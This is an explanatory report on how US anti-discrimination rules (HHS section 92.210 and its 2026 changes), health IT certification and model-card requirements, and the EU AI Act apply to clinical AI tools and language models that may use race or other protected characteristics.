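US hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their "patient care decision support tools" have inputs that measure race or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools (45 CFR 92.210, copy at CustomsMobile, 2024). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued this regulation in May 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The regulation doesn't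 forbid inputs that measure these characteristics.

The HHS antidiscrimination rule probably covers a chatbot that a hospital uses for clinical advice. It applies to algorithms and tools that guide diagnosis and treatment, according to the law firm Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, and even to a flowchart used for triage, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. But the duties fall on the users of AI, such as hospitals, doctors and insurers (Fierce Healthcare, *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI*). The regulation doesn't protect someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash at home, unless the company behind the chatbot also runs a federally funded health programme.

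The duty to identify inputs is hard to apply to language models. A hospital can check whether race is on the list of inputs to a kidney equation, but a language model has no such list. A note that states the patient's race arguably supplies an input that measures race, but a story about skipped tablets, or the word "claims", doesn't measure any of the characteristics in the regulation. A hospital following the same duty would not have flagged the care-management software for race either, because its developers had left race out. The general ban on discrimination still applies in these cases, but a hospital could comply with the duty to identify inputs without ever looking for discrimination of this kind.

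In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. Section 92.210 isn't among the affected provisions that HHS listed in the Federal Register (2026) in June 2026, and HHS confirmed in the same notice that the other provisions remain in force.

The second change is more important for race. In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the older law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Under that doctrine, a hospital could break the rules through a practice that harmed one racial group more than others, even unintentionally. HHS will now enforce Title VI only against intentional discrimination, though it will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intent.

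LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains that the change is limited to Title VI, so the duties in section 92.210 stand. But almost all the harms in this area are unintended, such as a model doing worse when patients mention money. The HHS office that enforces section 1557 gave up the disparate impact doctrine under Title VI, so it seems unlikely to pursue unintended harm vigorously under section 1557.

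HHS also removed a clause that let hospitals give race special consideration to reach groups they were not adequately serving. This isn't a ban, but a hospital that uses race to direct scarce care to an underserved group can no longer cite the clause in its defence.

Hospitals also depend on software companies to disclose which inputs their tools use. In December 2025, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, from the HHS office for health technology (ONC), proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria for medical record software. It also proposed dropping the requirement for AI "model cards", which describe how a model works and how its developers tested it. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the final rule of October 2026 kept most of the proposal's main aims but made far smaller changes. Without model cards, a hospital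 would have to obtain the list of inputs through its contract with the vendor.

### European data rules and criteria for keeping race

Developers need data on ethnicity to check whether a model works equally well for every ethnic group, but European data protection law restricts the use of such data. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must also limit who can see the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

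The provision concerns checking a model and doesn't determine whether the model should use ethnicity as an input. It also can't help where nobody has recorded ethnicity, as in Sweden's routine health data. Medical AI counts as high-risk mainly when it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or when it triages emergency patients. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't offer for medical use usually wouldn't count as high-risk, even if some doctors consult it.

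Hospitals that want to decide for themselves whether a model should use race or ancestry can use the criteria in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026). The article, written for executives who decide which AI products a US health system buys, also includes a checklist for auditing a product before purchase and sample contract clauses, which could replace some of what model cards provide. Runquist acknowledges that the evidence is most extensive on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

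Vyas and colleagues and the GUIDE panel disagree on whether a race term needs a causal explanation, but both assume that a model has a variable someone can keep or remove. A hospital using a language model can decide only which facts to give it, and the right facts can differ from one question to another, even for the same patient. For example, the hospital should include income when asking which heart drug to prescribe, but can safely omit it when asking about a head scan.
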